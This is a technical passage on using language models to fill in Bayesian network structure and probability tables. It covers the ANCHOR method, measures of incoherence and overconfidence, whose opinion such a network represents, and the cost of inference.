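ANCHOR builds a new network for each question. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, designed it to decide between two outcomes of an everyday situation:

1. The model writes sentences for and against each outcome, and extracts from them a long list of factors that could matter.
2. A clustering program groups similar factors. The model names the groups and removes duplicates.
3. For a particular question, the program retrieves the most similar factors. The model votes several times on which ones apply, then reviews the survivors.
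4. The model gives the probability of the first outcome given each remaining factor.
5. The program combines these numbers in two belief networks and takes a weighted average of the answers.

One network is simple Bayes. In the other, the model sorts the factors into groups, each under a hidden yes/no variable that depends on the outcome. This reduces double counting. Suppose two factors each give the first outcome a probability of 0.9, and their hidden variable is true with probability 0.8 under the first outcome and 0.2 under the second. If the outcomes start out equally likely, simple Bayes gives 0.81 / 0.82, or 0.988. The other network gives

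$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.01}{(0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.01) + (0.2 \times 0.81 + 0.8 \times 0.01)} \approx 0.79$$

This network also weakens evidence that has not been counted twice. Given only one of the factors, it puts the probability of the outcome at 0.74, although the language model's estimate was 0.9. This happens because the program takes the language model's estimate of the probability of the outcome given the factor and uses it as the probability of the factor given the hidden variable.

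Qiu and colleagues tested ANCHOR on Common2Sense, a set of everyday scenarios. Each test has two conditions that favour the same outcome, and the system has to match human judgement about which favours it more, or whether they favour it equally. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR had an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. BIRD, an earlier system of the same type, scored 0.53, asking the model directly for probabilities scored 0.47, and guessing scores 0.33. In a separate run, removing the network with hidden variables lowered ANCHOR's score from 0.60 to 0.51. With a smaller model, the score fell only from 0.57 to 0.56.

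This benchmark tests only the order of the probabilities, so a system could do well with numbers that are all too close to one half. On Today, a test of reasoning about time, ANCHOR chose the more plausible outcome in 82 percent of cases, while the same language model reasoning step by step without a network did so in 71 percent.

### Incoherent and overconfident answers

Like any belief network, one built from a language model's answers is always coherent. But if the language model's opinions are incoherent, a builder who asked different questions would get a different distribution.

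*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In one forecast of a stock's return, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 but gave the combined range 0.82 instead of 0.78. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents across 15 models. It rose when the questions linked several days or two stocks, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

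*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports a test that is closer to what a belief network does. Potash asked seven recent models for the probability of an event, then calculated the same probability from their answers about a hidden cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures differed by less than two percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, and some of these persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

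When a model's direct answer differed widely from the probability calculated from its network, the calculated probability was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer had the smaller average error for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5. Building a network can therefore make a model's answers worse. The gap between the two figures is still useful, because every model made larger errors where its gap was larger. A builder can ask the model for a few probabilities that the tables already imply, and treat large disagreements as a sign that some table entries need checking.

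Language models also sometimes get trends wrong. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rarely or never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, but in 28 to 33 percent of comparisons their probabilities moved the wrong way as the dose of a cause changed. A probability table with this fault could give a machine a lower probability of shutting down as it gets hotter.

Overconfidence varies between models. It matters because errors do the most harm in extreme entries, those near 0 or 1. Nafar and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with extreme probabilities and worst on networks with even ones, which suggests its answers are too extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also reports extreme estimates, in a comparison with earlier human answers about whether someone is a doctor or a nurse.

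### Whose opinion the network states

An interviewer can ask a pathologist why a probability is 0.2, and the pathologist may draw on past cases to answer. A language model is trained on text by many writers who disagree, and its answer may not match what any of them believes.

When a language model plays the experts, it remains unclear whose opinion the network represents. Averaging over 100 imaginary customers reduces random variation, but it cannot remove a mistake that the model makes in every role. The roles do produce some variety, though not necessarily the kind of disagreement found among real specialists. When Babakov and colleagues had GPT-4 play nine experts, the number of differences between two experts' graphs averaged 37 percent of the number of arcs in the published network.

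The probability a language model states may leave out information that the model would act on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a decision in another. If the stated probability contained all that a model knew about the diagnosis, also knowing its decision would not help to predict who had the disease. The decisions did help, though only slightly for the strongest models.

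Rahul and Chowdhury have a person build the graph, and that person can also inspect and change every probability table. The network represents the person's opinion to the extent that they have checked the numbers. Rahul and Chowdhury also recommend recording the model version, prompts and personas so that others can trace the source of each number.

### Cheap numbers and the cost of inference

Each request in the virtual survey cost about 0.07 cents. At that price and the survey's speed, filling in the table of a yes/no variable with twenty yes/no parents, one request per row, would cost about $730 and take ten days. Nafar and colleagues found that models beat the baselines on tables with up to five parents, but this doesn't establish that the answers would be good with twenty.

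Getting probabilities from a language model doesn't reduce the computation that inference requires. A model could supply the 3,481 probabilities for the 30 × 30 grid in the previous section for less than $3, but the grid's clique tree would be as large as before.

Language models could make this problem more common, because an expert's limited patience no longer keeps the graph sparse. Pairwise questions produced a graph for Hailfinder with at least 485 extra arcs, more than eight per variable.

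None of these systems limits its graph specifically to keep inference fast. PromptBN checks for cycles but not for treewidth. ReActBN's score penalises extra probabilities, which discourages large tables but allows a large treewidth. Rahul and Chowdhury count requests to the language model in their cost analysis, and their network has only 1,944 combinations of values, few enough to list. ANCHOR's network with hidden variables is a tree, so exact inference takes time proportional to the number of factors, but Qiu and colleagues chose that shape to represent dependence between factors. A PromptBN user could easily triangulate each proposed graph and ask for a sparser one if the largest clique is too big.
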